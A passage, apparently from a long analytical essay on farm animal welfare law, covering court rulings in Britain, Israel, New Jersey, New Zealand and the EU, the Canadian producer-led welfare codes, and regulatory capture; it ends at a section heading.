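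Witnesses for McDonald's argued that farmers have a commercial reason to treat animals well, since contented animals grow better. Bell replied that a farmer can keep an animal generally content and still mistreat it in some ways when that is profitable. He accepted a campaigner's evidence that a single chicken is worth so little that a producer can expect to lose a percentage of them and still make a profit.

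The judge held McDonald's responsible only for farms it could influence. These were the chicken and egg suppliers it had chosen, and British pig suppliers that were few enough to supervise. He did not hold it responsible for the many thousands of independent cattle farmers, because nobody had shown that the company controlled them.

The findings have some weaknesses as evidence, because a single judge made them and he admitted that he had often found it hard to decide what animals feel. But most of the trial's difficulties worked against Steel and Morris, who had to prove cruelty, had no lawyers in court for most of the case, and were refused permission by McDonald's to inspect its British suppliers. Much of the evidence about conditions came from the company's own witnesses. McDonald's, which spent more than $16 million on lawyers according to Wolfson, did not appeal against the findings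 on animals.

The judgment settled only a libel claim, so it did not make any of these practices illegal. Wolfson thought its most important lesson was that farmers could continue common practices that a court had found cruel in the ordinary sense, because those practices were not cruel in the legal sense.

### Foie gras in Israel

The Supreme Court of Israel had more power to change what farmers did. In Noah v Attorney General (2003), a federation of animal protection groups challenged regulations that let farmers keep force-feeding geese within certain limits. To produce foie gras, a worker repeatedly pushes a tube down the bird's throat and pumps in feed until the liver is fatty and swollen. Israel had a substantial foie gras industry at the time, and its 1994 animal protection law prohibited torture, cruelty and abuse.

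The court struck down the regulations by two votes to one. Justice Tova Strasberg-Cohen accepted in the leading opinion that agricultural needs can justify some suffering. But the court had to weigh the birds' suffering against people's need for the product, and foie gras is a luxury. The regulations did too little to reduce severe suffering, so they defeated the purpose of the law under which the government had made them. The judges delayed the ruling's effect until 2005 to give farmers time to adjust. Justice Asher Grunis dissented, giving more weight to the farmers' livelihoods.

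The majority used a proportionality test like the one in Ford v Wiley. The result of such a test depends heavily on how a judge describes the purpose of the practice. Foie gras was a relatively easy case because it is a luxury however one describes it, and producing a luxury is a minor purpose. Eggs are less clear. A court may accept a good deal of suffering in battery cages if their purpose is to feed people, which is very important, but the cages are much harder to defend if their purpose is to make eggs slightly cheaper than those from a barn.

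### New Jersey and the meaning of "humane"

In 1996 New Jersey's legislature told the state agriculture department to write rules for the "humane" raising, keeping, treatment and sale of livestock, an unusual word for such a standard. The department was to consult the agricultural experiment station at Rutgers University. If a farmer followed the rules, courts would presume that the treatment was not cruel. The governor vetoed the $50,000 legislators had set aside for the work. The department had six months to write the rules but took more than eight years, adopting them in June 2004.

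It defined "humane" generously, as "marked by compassion, sympathy, and consideration for the welfare of animals". It also said it had designed the rules to foster the industry's growth, and cited the governor's instruction to keep farming profitable.

The rules for each species included a safe harbour for "routine husbandry practices". The first draft defined these as techniques that farmers commonly used and accepted as necessary or beneficial. After critics objected that this was vague and would protect inhumane practices, the department changed the definition to techniques "commonly taught" by veterinary schools, land-grant colleges (universities with a public mission to teach agriculture) and agricultural extension agents, who advise farmers. The New Jersey Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (NJSPCA), other campaign groups and several farms challenged the rules. An intermediate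 court upheld all the rules.

In *New Jersey Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously struck down the safe harbour for two reasons. One was the statute's wording. Pennsylvania had exempted "normal" farming and Colorado "accepted" practices, but New Jersey's legislators had chosen the word "humane", and the department could not read it as "routine".

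The court also held that the department had handed to others a decision that the legislature had assigned to it. Its rule accepted any practice commonly taught by any veterinary school, agricultural college or extension agent, in New Jersey or apparently anywhere else in the world. The judges found no evidence that officials had reviewed what these institutions taught before adopting the rule. The department did not try to collect their curricula until the case was before the Supreme Court. Bernard Rollin, a specialist in animal welfare, argued in a brief to the court that veterinary schools teach many practices because they raise productivity, without regard for the animal. To the extent that colleges teach what farmers already do, the rule indirectly judged practices by whether farmers commonly used them.

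In this part of the ruling, the judges objected mainly that the department had not checked what it was approving. They said they would have had no objection if it had studied particular colleges and chosen those whose teaching met its definition of humane, and they suggested Rutgers as a possibility.

#### What else fell, and what survived

The court rejected the permission to dock the tails of dairy cattle, which means amputating the lower part. The American and Canadian veterinary associations opposed routine docking. The American association said docking did not benefit the animal and could cause distress in fly season, when a cow needs her tail. The department pointed to possible gains in milk quality and udder health, but conceded that the science was inconclusive and said it "discourages" the practice, as did the industry's own trade group. The judges found nothing in the record to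 support the permission. The legislature had asked for practices that the department found to be humane, so a lack of proof that docking was inhumane was not enough.

The court's ruling on castration, beak trimming and cutting turkeys' toes was more mixed. The rules allowed a "knowledgeable individual" to perform these procedures in a way that would "minimize pain", but defined neither phrase. One farm might therefore require veterinary training while another accepted anyone who had once watched a colleague. The court called the rule circular because it treated a procedure as humane if a knowledgeable person performed it, without specifying what that person had to know. The court struck down this blanket permission but agreed that the department could allow the procedures under a proper standard.

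The court accepted that these procedures benefit animals "in light of their living conditions". Beak trimming, for instance, reduces pecking and cannibalism in a flock. The challengers argued that most of this behaviour would not occur if farmers gave the animals more room. The court declined to consider that argument because the statute did not say whether animals should live in close quarters, so it took the crowding as given when it judged the injury and did not ask whether the crowding was humane.

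The court upheld the rules allowing farmers to keep sows in crates and to send to slaughter cattle that could not stand. It also upheld the rule allowing crates and tethers for veal calves, although New Jersey had no veal farms. Some studies supported the department on sows, including a 2004 review which concluded that stalls and well-managed pens generally produced similar welfare. Because the challengers also had studies supporting their position, the court found a real scientific dispute and left the choice to the department.

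The ruling did not ban tail docking or any other practice. Farmers could still dock cows' tails, but they no longer had a legal presumption in favour of doing so. A prosecutor would still have to prove cruelty in the usual way.

#### How the department rewrote the rule

The farming community saw the case as a minor defeat. In the New Jersey Department of Agriculture's *Humane Treatment of Livestock* (2010), delegates to the state's farm convention said the court had "largely upheld" the standards. The governor had granted an 18-month extension to let officials study new guidance from industry, other governments and the World Organisation for Animal Health. The delegates also complained that the SPCAs were ignoring the rules and judging farms by "individual and arbitrary standards".

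The main changes took effect in February 2012, and the New Jersey Department of Agriculture's *Humane Treatment of Domestic Livestock* (2017) contains the version that the department later readopted. The revised rules no longer defined "routine husbandry practices" or gave them a general safe harbour. Only practices named in the rules were presumed humane. Others could still be judged humane on the basis of sources such as a livestock handbook and veterinary guidelines. Farmers could dock a cow's tail only if a vet decided that the individual animal needed it, which was far stricter than the earlier permission.

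Other parts of the new text changed less. A "knowledgeable individual" could be someone who had taken a listed course, watched a vet's demonstration, or learned from others "on a site, such as a family farm". The court had said that the department might be able to include family training if it set objective criteria and had evidence for them. The definition set no criteria for what the relatives had to know, so a farmer could qualify by learning the local custom. The standard for housing veal calves was still the guide published by the American Veal Association, the producers' trade body.

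### British Columbia: "reasonable and generally accepted"

The British Columbia case that Animal Justice brought in November 2026 raises a similar problem. The province's Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act applies to farm animals as well as pets. But, as Law360 Canada explains, section 24.02(c) rules out a conviction if an animal's distress results from "reasonable and generally accepted practices of animal management". On its face, this requires a practice to be both reasonable and generally accepted, so the exemption should not protect a farmer whose practice is common but unreasonable.

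For commercial farms, the B.C. Government's *Animal Care Codes of Practice Regulation* (2019) settles both questions by recognising the requirements and recommendations in a list of codes as "reasonable and generally accepted practices". The codes cover animals from beef cattle to mink and come from the National Farm Animal Care Council, a private body in which producers have a large role. The regulation names a particular edition of each code, such as the 2009 edition for dairy cattle, so a stricter edition would not narrow the defence until the government amended the list.

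Animal Justice has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the regulation. According to Guttman, the group argues that the Act lets the government make regulations about which practices are generally accepted, but does not let it declare them reasonable. If the group wins, a court hearing a cruelty case could accept a code as proof that a practice is common and still decide for itself whether it is reasonable.

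Before the petition, the B.C. Government said that the regulation provides "further protection for farm animals" by establishing what the reasonable and generally accepted practices are. This argument has some merit. The BC SPCA, the charity that enforces the Act, once campaigned for a regulation of this kind. It argued in *Urge BC to Ensure Humane Treatment of Dairy Cattle* that the province's minimum standards were unclear to farmers and the public, and that referring to the national codes in a regulation would solve the problem. Without a written standard, courts rely on testimony from experts such as vets and leaders of the industry concerned, according to the BC SPCA's *Farm animals help topics*. A prosecutor might well prefer a published code that animal welfare experts had helped to write.

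The Vancouver Humane Society, citing the lawyer Anna Pippus, points out that an earlier regulation brought the dairy code into law as a defence for farmers without requiring them to follow it. The 2019 regulation does the same, so ignoring the code is not in itself an offence, and a prosecutor still has to prove distress.

It is also unclear who must accept a practice for it to count as generally accepted. One version of the BC SPCA's explanation describes such practices as "commonly used by those responsible" for the animals, while another version describes them as "commonly accepted by society". A practice could easily meet only one of these descriptions.

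The New Jersey ruling only partly helps Animal Justice. It supports the view that officials should not treat a demanding word in a statute as if it meant "common". But the New Jersey judges objected to a regulator that had approved a large body of unexamined teaching, whereas British Columbia has approved specific, dated documents that anyone can read. The New Jersey department had clear authority to decide what was humane, and Animal Justice's strongest argument is that British Columbia's government has no comparable authority to decide what is reasonable.

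### Do judges know enough about farming?

A common objection to all of these cases is that judges, who are not farmers or vets, should not decide how to keep livestock. The New Jersey court largely agreed, and declined to say whether any practice was objectively humane because that would imply that judges understood the science better than the department. Bell had a related worry, that people tend to interpret animals' experience in human terms.

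Judges rely on expert witnesses in farming cases, as they do in cases about surgery and engineering, where they also lack expertise. But expertise answers only part of the question of whether a practice is cruel. Gregory, the scientist who impressed Bell most, said that he did not use the words "cruel" or "cruelty" in his profession and preferred to avoid terms that involved a moral judgement when giving scientific evidence. A vet can say how much a procedure hurts, for how long, and what it prevents. Whether cheaper eggs justify that much pain is a moral question, and egg producers are not impartial about it because they make their living from eggs.

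A court can also take the more modest step of checking whether a regulator has evidence for its decision, as the New Jersey judges did with tail docking. Without knowing much about cows, they could see that two veterinary associations opposed the practice and that the department had almost no evidence in its favour. This kind of review stops a regulator that has no evidence but rarely one that has some, so it usually favours existing practice.

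Bell found it cruel to keep sows in stalls for nearly their whole lives, while the New Jersey court let the department's approval of crates stand. The courts heard different evidence, which may explain some of the difference, but they were also answering different questions. Bell had to decide for himself whether the stalls were cruel. The New Jersey judges had to decide whether officials had acted arbitrarily in allowing crates, so they could have had serious doubts about crates and still ruled as they did.

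### Three tests and a cow's tail

Suppose a dairy farmer docks the tails of forty cows without pain relief, in a district where most dairies do the same. The farmer says docking keeps the milkers clean and the udders healthy.

Under a custom test, the court only has to find out how many dairies dock their cows' tails, and the farmer wins because the practice is common. If most neighbouring dairies stopped docking over the next ten years, a farmer who continued could lose, even though docking would hurt the cows as much as before.

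Under a reasonableness test, the farmer would probably lose. A competent dairy farmer would know that vets see no benefit to the cow, and could trim the hair at the end of the tail instead. Not giving pain relief would also be hard to justify if it was cheap and available. But the test concerns the quality of the farmer's decision, so someone who docked tails years earlier on a vet's advice, before the evidence weighed against docking, might have acted reasonably.

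Tail docking is harder to justify under a proportionality test. The cow suffers acute pain from the cut, and for the rest of her life she is less able to keep off flies. Pain relief would treat the pain but not the lasting harm. Researchers have not managed to establish the benefit to be weighed against these harms. The farmer's good faith and skill do not change that balance.

The difference between the last two tests is clearer if the facts are slightly better for the farmer. If good trials found that docking saved a few dollars per cow, a sensible dairy farmer might dock, and a court that asked only what such a farmer would do could acquit. A court applying Ford v Wiley would still have to ask whether a few dollars justified the injury, and Lord Coleridge's remark about forty shillings suggests that they would not. If docking also prevented a painful udder infection, the cow would benefit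 too, and the farmer would have a much better case.

Even then, the answer could depend on which farm conditions the court took for granted. Docking might be more useful on a farm where cows stand in deep muck. If the court accepted the muck as part of the cows' living conditions, as the New Jersey judges accepted crowding when they considered beak trimming, it could find docking proportionate. It probably would not if it asked why the farmer hadn't cleaned the yard.

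## Welfare codes written by producers, and how they change over time

A court that relies on a code of practice is relying on whoever wrote it. In Canada, the industry concerned puts together a committee to write the code under the rules of the National Farm Animal Care Council (NFACC). British Columbia relies on NFACC codes in the regulation that Animal Justice is challenging. The council has published its procedure in unusual detail, so we can see where producers have influence and where they don't.

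### Who writes a Canadian code

NFACC develops a code only if the national trade group for that species, such as the Canadian Pork Council for pigs, starts the process. The trade group then assembles the committee and usually appoints the chair. It asks outside bodies to nominate their own representatives, and NFACC intends every organisation on the committee to accept who the members are.

A committee can have up to 15 members, with a target of four producers from different regions and stages of production. The procedure names nine other kinds of member. If each kind sends one person, the seats divide like this:

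| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Producers | 4 |
| Transporter, processor, and retailer or restaurant | 3 |
| Federal and provincial government | 2 |
| Vet and animal welfare researcher | 2 |
| Provincial enforcement authority | 1 |
| Animal advocacy association | 1 |

Seven of these thirteen people work for businesses that make money from the animals, and one comes from an advocacy group. This count probably overstates the imbalance, because the enforcement officer may work for an SPCA, and vets and researchers often argue for better conditions. Actual committees vary, and the one behind the 2014 pig code had 17 members, according to WCVM Today's *Canada's pig code of practice released*.

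The committee works by consensus, so every member must agree with the result or at least accept it. This formally gives the lone advocate a veto, but producers have a stronger one because their trade group can decline to open the code at all. If the advocacy groups affiliated with the council refuse to take part because their values conflict with the industry's, the Canadian Veterinary Medical Association finds a substitute advocate and the work goes ahead. When members can't agree on a change, the old text presumably stands, so consensus favours whichever side prefers the existing rule.

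A separate scientific committee supplies the evidence. It has about six researchers, nominated by the veterinary association and two scientific societies. They agree with the code committee on the three to six welfare issues that most need a review, then spend about a year summarising the research. Outside reviewers check the resulting report, in which the scientists are not allowed to make recommendations. For example, the scientists might report how often sows injure each other at various densities, but the code committee decides how many injuries are acceptable and sets the floor area accordingly.

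This division of labour makes some sense, since how much injury to accept is not a scientific question. It also lets the public check the committee's work, because the council releases the scientific report no later than the draft code and anyone can compare the two during a 60-day comment period. But the committee doesn't have to follow the report. Under the council's guiding principles, it can draw on industry experience and even anecdotal evidence as well as peer-reviewed research, and every requirement should be practical and take account of its economic effects.

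Much of the money for this is public rather than from producers. The council uses funds from the federal agriculture department to cover the meetings, a research writer, a manager who drafts the code, and the translation. The trade group pays for reprints, and anyone who requests an amendment must help find the money for it. But an older NFACC brochure credits the funding to the AgriMarketing Program, a government scheme meant to help sell Canadian farm products.

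### Requirements and recommendations

Each code contains requirements and recommended practices. Requirements use the word "must" and set the minimum for everyone who keeps the species. A farm that doesn't meet them may have to correct the problem or lose buyers, and governments can make them enforceable by regulation. Recommended practices describe better care, but by the council's definition, ignoring them does not put a farm below an acceptable standard.

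The rules for pregnant sows show how much can depend on whether a standard is required or only recommended. Many sows spend most of their pregnancy, which lasts about 115 days, in a metal stall barely larger than their bodies. The pig code requires producers to move towards group housing. Under wording that a review panel proposed in 2020, a farm could keep a sow in a stall for up to 28 days after breeding and would then have to let her out. That limit is a requirement, but the floor space she gets in the group, roughly two square metres, is only a recommendation. A farm could therefore release every sow on day 28 and crowd the group pen for most of the next 12 weeks without breaking a numerical limit on space.

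EU law, by comparison, requires 2.25 square metres per sow in most groups. The Canadian panel evidently saw the problem, because it proposed making the recommended space a requirement, according to the *PSC 2022 Code of Practice update* (2023) from Prairie Swine Centre, a pig research centre in Saskatchewan.

A requirement with a number in it can still be lenient. NFACC's guidance to committees gives the example of a rule that catching crews need retraining if more than 2 percent of birds arrive at the slaughter plant with broken wings. Under that rule, 120 chickens on a truck carrying 6,000 could have broken wings without the crew needing retraining. Still, an auditor could check compliance with this rule more easily than with an instruction to handle birds gently.

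### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics of producer-led codes often call them an example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of those it exists to protect. The best-known version of this idea is in the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few firms with a lot at stake will organise, unlike millions of customers who each have little at stake. In one test, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s and found looser limits in states where more farms had their own trucks.

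On Stigler's theory, almost any rule that an industry likes can look like capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. Regulation has to turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required.

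Unlike corruption, which involves an illicit exchange such as a bribe for a favourable decision, capture can be legal. For example, an official who has worked among pig farmers for twenty years may sincerely believe that whatever benefits the farmers also benefits their pigs.

An honest compromise can also give producers much of what they want, but the other side has a real chance of winning something, and the people who made the compromise can explain what they traded for what. Ignorance can produce bad rules as well. A regulator that merely lacked expertise would change a bad rule once it had better information, whereas a captured regulator would find a reason to keep it.

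Code committees don't fit this theory neatly. The council's procedure gives producers seats and lets them start the process, so they have influence by design and haven't taken over an independent regulator. Anyone alleging capture would have to argue that producers repeatedly get their way when welfare conflicts with cost, including on points they had already conceded.

### Why producers tend to win

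Stigler's point about organisation applies strongly to farming. A leaked European Commission draft to end cages for hens estimates that production costs would rise by about 0.3 euro cents per egg, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more if farmers passed on the whole cost. Commercial hens lay an average of 266 eggs a year, according to G4Food's Romanian article *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*, so a farm with 100,000 hens would have to recover about €80,000 a year, and it would have to borrow for new buildings first. Farmers therefore have good reason to join a lobby over the proposal, which shoppers have hardly any reason to read.

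Hens can't organise, however much they stand to gain, whereas the customers in Stigler's theory could if the cost to them grew large enough. Hens depend on charities, and on people who care enough to support them, to argue on their behalf.

Regulators also rely on producers to know what a conversion costs, how many animals get hurt and how many barns have changed over. In Canada the trade group sets up the technical panel that reviews each code after five years, and the panel reports on how far farms have adopted the code, partly from the industry's own assessment programmes. A producer who wants more time has more reason to describe the difficult conversions than the easy ones, which can skew the information even if everything the producer reports is true.

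People move between farming and government too. Andrew Hoggard, the minister who announced New Zealand's new pig rules in 2025, was previously president of Federated Farmers, the country's main farming lobby. Farming experience is useful in an agriculture minister, but it probably affects whose problems seem most urgent.

Agriculture ministries commonly have a duty both to promote farming and to protect animals. New Jersey's department designed its "humane" standards partly to foster the industry's growth. The New Zealand Government (2025) described the aims of its pig bill as good welfare practices, certainty for the industry and continued productivity. A ministry with these aims can count a rule that reduces output as a failure even if the rule improves the pigs' welfare.

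The conflict is harder to notice when officials measure welfare by growth or output. Output is some evidence of welfare, since sick animals tend to grow badly. But NFACC warns its scientists that people judge welfare in at least three ways: by an animal's health and productivity, by how it feels, and by whether it can behave naturally. People using different criteria can draw different conclusions from the same findings. The modern laying hen does very well by productivity, laying far more eggs than her wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, which lays 10 to 15 a year. However, G4Food explains that the calcium for the extra eggs comes from the hen's bones, which leaves her prone to osteoporosis and fractures, and that a cage weakens her bones further because she can't exercise.

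### Canada's sow stall deadline

The 2014 pig code gave producers ten years to move sows from stalls to group housing. In October 2020, a plan emerged to extend the deadline from 2024 to 2029. *More support needed to help mother pigs have better welfare conditions* (2020), by the charity World Animal Protection, lists the Covid-19 pandemic among the reasons.

The technical panel reviewing the code gave others. It said that the 2014 committee had "severely underestimated" how hard it would be to adapt different barns, as quoted in The Western Producer's *quit stalling group tells hog sector*. The panel also thought that the committee might have put too much weight on how much space sows had and too little on the quality of that space, and that much remained unknown about the best way to convert. Cost was another obstacle. The review estimated that converting would cost $500 to $3,500 per sow,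 according to Agri007's *Sow crate ban deadline extended* (2020), a post on a farm news blog, and found that farmers had trouble getting loans. At that rate, a farm with 1,000 sows would need $500,000 to $3.5 million.

The point about quality is the best of these reasons, because it concerns the sows. In a badly designed group pen, sows fight over food and the weaker ones get hurt, so a rushed conversion could replace one kind of suffering with another. Cost is a weaker reason, because the expense of new housing was already well known in 2014 and is presumably why the code allowed ten years. About 60 percent of operations were on course to have loose housing by 2024, so the change was feasible for most farms, though the other 40 percent may have had the most awkward barns and the least money.

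It is unclear whether anyone formally changed the deadline. Agri007 reported on 17 October 2020 that the date had moved, but six days later World Animal Protection still called the change a proposal. By January 2021, The Pig Site's *Canada pushes gestation crate phase-out deadline to 2029* (2021) gave 2029 as the new date. But Prairie Swine Centre records that although the public comments led to no significant alterations, the group could not reach consensus, which the council's procedure requires for an amendment.

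If the amendment failed, the 2014 wording still applies and its deadline has passed. The industry would then have postponed the requirement by acting as if it had changed. The Farms.com article *market forces at play in sow housing* gives some support to this reading. In it, Wand, an Ontario agriculture ministry specialist who thought the delay sensible, said that "the industry made that decision" together.

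The sows may have lost other protections as well as the five years. Besides the compulsory floor space in groups, the panel also proposed proper enrichment for sows still in stalls after 2024. Producers might reasonably have accepted both measures in return for a later date, and an advocate might have found the whole package tolerable. Without an agreement, neither measure is required.

Wand expected buyers to keep pressing for group housing whatever the code required, and many large operators in western Canada were already converting. The council began a full revision of the pig code in May 2025. The revision is due by 2028, according to McDonald (2025), in *Why Pork Producers Should Care About Canada's Pig Code Update*, so a new committee will have the chance to move the 2029 date again before it arrives.

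### New Zealand's farrowing crates

In New Zealand, a statutory committee, the National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee, drafts the welfare codes. Its guideline on codes, NAWAC (2024), states that "good practice" does not mean established or current practice, so custom does not set the standard.

A farrowing crate holds a sow almost immobile around the time she gives birth and while she nurses, mainly so that she doesn't lie on her piglets. The authorities accepted that farrowing crates and sow stalls fell short of New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999, but allowed them under an exemption for "exceptional circumstances" (New Zealand Law Society, *Lawyers celebrate justice for animals*, 2020). Parliament repealed the exemption in 2015, but in 2018 the government issued regulations and a pig code that still allowed farrowing crates, and stalls for mating.

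The New Zealand Animal Law Association and the campaign group SAFE took the government to court. In November 2020 Justice Helen Cull ruled that the regulations on crates and stalls, and the matching minimum standards in the code, were contrary to the purpose of the Act and invalid, according to the law firm Franks Ogilvie's *Case Brief* (2020). Farmers Weekly (2020) reported that she found the 2018 standards had bypassed Parliament's earlier changes, which aimed to phase the practices out, and that she directed the minister to consider new regulations to phase them out.

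The campaigners' press release on Scoop, *Wellington High Court Finds Farrowing Crate Minimum Standards Unlawful*, points out that the ruling relied on the advisory committee's own internal view that crates were inconsistent with the Act. The rules allowed the crates even though the experts had the right answer, so lack of expertise doesn't explain what happened.

Pig farmers had a serious argument for crates. Ian Carter, a former chairman of the industry body New Zealand Pork, told the NZ Herald that crates save "millions" of piglets around the world each year and that no other system came close. Piglets suffer when their mothers crush them, so this is a welfare argument as well as a commercial one. It is strongest for the first few days after birth, when piglets are most vulnerable, and much weaker for keeping the sow in a crate for a month.

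After the ruling, the government gave farmers until 18 December 2025. The replacement law took effect one day before that deadline. New Zealand Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Regulations for Management of Pigs) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) went from introduction to royal assent in eleven weeks, and Parliament completed the last three stages in a single day. It keeps the old crate rules for another ten years and then replaces them with shorter limits. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *changes to the code of welfare for pigs and associated regulations* sets these beside the existing ones:

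| Confinement | Existing limit | New limit | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrowing crate | 33 days in total | 3 days before birth and 4 days after | 19 December 2035 |
| Crate for a sow fostering piglets | An additional week | One period of up to 36 hours | 19 December 2035 |
| Mating stall | 7 days per reproductive cycle | 3 hours at a time, with at least 3 hours between | 19 December 2026 |

Growing pigs will also get more room from 2035. The Act sets their minimum lying space in square metres at 0.034 × (weight in kilograms)^0.67, which is about 0.74 square metres for a 100-kilogram pig.

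The new limits are an improvement. Four days of crating after birth cover much of the time when piglets are most at risk, and the sow is then free for the rest of the nursing period. But under the Act, the regulations that Justice Cull had found unlawful are valid and "always" have been. And if the minister is satisfied that a code standard is needed for consistency with those regulations, the standard counts as complying with the purposes of the Animal Welfare Act. The campaigners had won by comparing the rules with those purposes, and Parliament has ruled out that comparison for pig confinement until 2035.

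The government said it wanted to give farmers enough time and certainty. The ministry had recommended a five-year transition for the crate and stall rules, according to a note to a proposed amendment in New Zealand Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Regulations for Management of Pigs) Amendment Bill*. The minister preferred a transition lasting until December 2035, as a Cabinet summary from the Ministry for Primary Industries confirms. The final Act allowed ten years for crates but only one for mating stalls.

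From December 2026, a company that keeps a sow in a mating stall for too long can be fined up to NZ$25,000. The crate regulation for 2035 makes it an offence to use a crate that is too small, but it creates no specific offence for keeping a sow in a crate beyond the seven-day limit, which is the more important limit. Prosecutors might still be able to use other parts of the Animal Welfare Act.

Carpenter and Moss's test gives a mixed result here. Policy moved away from what a court had said the law required and towards what producers wanted, against the ministry's own advice. But elected politicians made the change in public and accepted a large cut in crate time at the end of it. Voters can hold them responsible for the decision, which they could not easily do with the 2018 code.

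### The European cage bans

Producers sometimes lose disputes over welfare rules. In 1999 the EU adopted a ban on barren battery cages, the bare wire cages in which most European laying hens then lived. Egg producers asked for more time as the deadline approached, but the ban took effect in 2012 as planned.

The EU rule let farmers keep hens in cages if they switched to enriched ones, which have a nest, litter, a perch and at least 750 square centimetres per hen. That is almost exactly the 116 square inches that California's officials chose when they had to interpret Proposition 2. About 135 million hens, or 34.5 percent of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025.

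Campaigners responded with a petition called End the Cage Age, which drew around 1.4 million signatures. In June 2021 the European Commission announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for all the farm animals in the petition. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Οι πολίτες αποκτούν λόγο και η Κομισιόν υποχρεώσεις* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, cites a Financial Times report that the Commission abandoned the plan in September 2023, while its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was seeking a second term and a draft assessment put the extra cost to the industry at about 15 percent. Officially, the Commission still intended to act but needed to consult further, particularly with farmers, and it gave no new date.

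The petition's organisers sued, and on 25 November 2026 the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had failed to act, because it must keep an up-to-date timeline for as long as it says it intends to legislate. The court's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026) explains that without a date, citizens can't take part in the debate in an informed way and the European Parliament can't assess progress. The ruling doesn't force the Commission to propose a ban by a particular date, and the Commission could still drop the commitment if it did so openly.

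The court also upheld the Commission's refusal to show the organisers its file. They had asked for it after reports of lobbying by large farming interests, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*. The timing and the cost estimate are consistent with industry pressure, but capture is hard to prove or rule out because the public can't see the documents that show who asked for what.

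The Commission plans to present a proposal on hens on 9 December 2026. The leaked draft would give existing cage farms 12 years to convert, which could mean until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. It would require new or refurbished units to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and would end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and proposals on pigs are not due until the second quarter of 2027.

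Much of the dispute in Europe over ending cages is now about how long the change should take and who should pay for it. Spain's egg industry broadly supports the end of cages but wants more than 12 years and extra compensation, according to Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026). A university study put the investment needed in Spain alone at €2.3 billion. Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști* reports a complaint by Copa-Cogeca, the main EU farm lobby, that the Commission has no credible plan to fund the change. The same article cites the campaign federation Eurogroup for Animals, which says some egg farms converted in five years and argues that dedicated funding makes this possible.

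Britain may move faster. Defra has proposed banning new enriched cages from January 2027 and existing ones by January 2032. Its consultation drew about 39,000 responses and closed in March 2026. In late November the government had not decided, though ministers had promised a decision before the end of the year.

### The case for letting producers write the codes

Producers know things about barns that nobody else does, as the Canadian panel's point about group housing shows. A rule-writer who has never managed sows could easily specify a generous floor area and overlook the feeding system, which strongly affects whether the sows fight. Florian Possberg, who chaired the 2014 pig committee, described its aim in WCVM Today as finding what was best for the animals but "also reasonable and practical for the industry".

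Producers may also follow a code that they helped to write. NFACC calls its codes a "change management tool" that improves welfare step by step. Some Canadian industries have ways to make their members comply. Representatives of the poultry industry told the House of Commons of Canada that under supply management, the system that controls how much poultry and how many eggs farmers produce, national agencies help to ensure that farmers follow the codes. Some advocates value the process as well. Ian Duncan, who represented the country's humane societies on a poultry code committee, said in Manitoba Co-operator's *Poultry care codes released* that it was a concrete step forward and that everyone had been heard.

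However, consent works best for changes that cost little or that buyers already want. Producers, vets and advocates had all agreed to the sow stall deadline, but it didn't hold when the time came to pay for the change.

The most serious argument for deferring to producers is that strict rules may move production abroad. If Britain bans cages without equivalent restrictions on imported eggs, cheaper imports could undercut British farmers, according to a report covered in FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026). Shoppers would then buy eggs from hens kept in similar or worse conditions, and British farmers would lose business without any benefit to hens.

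Something like this may have happened with pork. Britain banned sow stalls in 1999, well before most of its competitors. Over the following decade, its breeding herd shrank by roughly 40 percent and imports took a larger share of the market. Disease outbreaks and a strong pound also hurt British pig farmers in those years, so the effect of the ban is hard to isolate.

The risk is a reason to apply the same standard to imports, and the leaked EU draft reportedly includes comparable welfare requirements for poultry products from abroad. It supports a weaker domestic standard only where a government can't apply its standard to imports, or where the animals abroad live in worse conditions. It also has little to do with who should write the code, because an independent committee could consider trade just as well as a committee of producers and would have less reason to exaggerate the risk.

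### Telling drift from a justified delay

A welfare standard drifts when it moves towards what suits producers without any new reason that concerns the animals. Postponing a deadline isn't proof of drift. The committee may have set the date too early, and if most farms could meet it only by building bad housing, it should be postponed.

A delay is usually easier to justify when it responds to something people didn't know when they set the standard. The Canadian panel had learned something about the quality of group pens since 2014, which could justify a delay for farms that had not yet chosen a design. People already knew in 2014 that barns cost money, so cost does not justify a delay in the same way. In New Zealand, the 2020 ruling gave farmers five years' warning. Giving them "certainty" is a poor reason to extend the deadline, because they already knew when it was.

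It also matters whether the body in charge needs stronger evidence to tighten a standard than to loosen one. NFACC's procedure makes tightening harder. It allows amendments for several reasons, including scientific advances, trade obstacles and requirements that have proved impracticable, but every amendment needs the industry's support. Even if a researcher found that stalls were worse than anyone had thought, NFACC could not bring the deadline forward without that support. Advocates have a seat on the technical panel and can withhold their agreement from a delay. That should have protected the 2024 date, but the industry seems to have adopted 2029 anyway.

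A justified delay should also leave the animals better off in the meantime, as the Canadian panel's proposals on enrichment and floor space would have done. New Zealand's Act improves conditions for sows in mating stalls from December 2026, but for nine more years its only requirement for sows in farrowing crates is that farmers keep records.

Finally, a government can make another delay harder to justify. Farmers who install new cages during a transition have a strong case for more time, because they would have to write off expensive equipment when it ends. The leaked EU draft would address this by requiring new and refurbished units to be cage-free almost at once, so a farmer couldn't install new cages in 2030 and then cite the cost of replacing them in 2040.

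## How often farms are inspected and prosecuted

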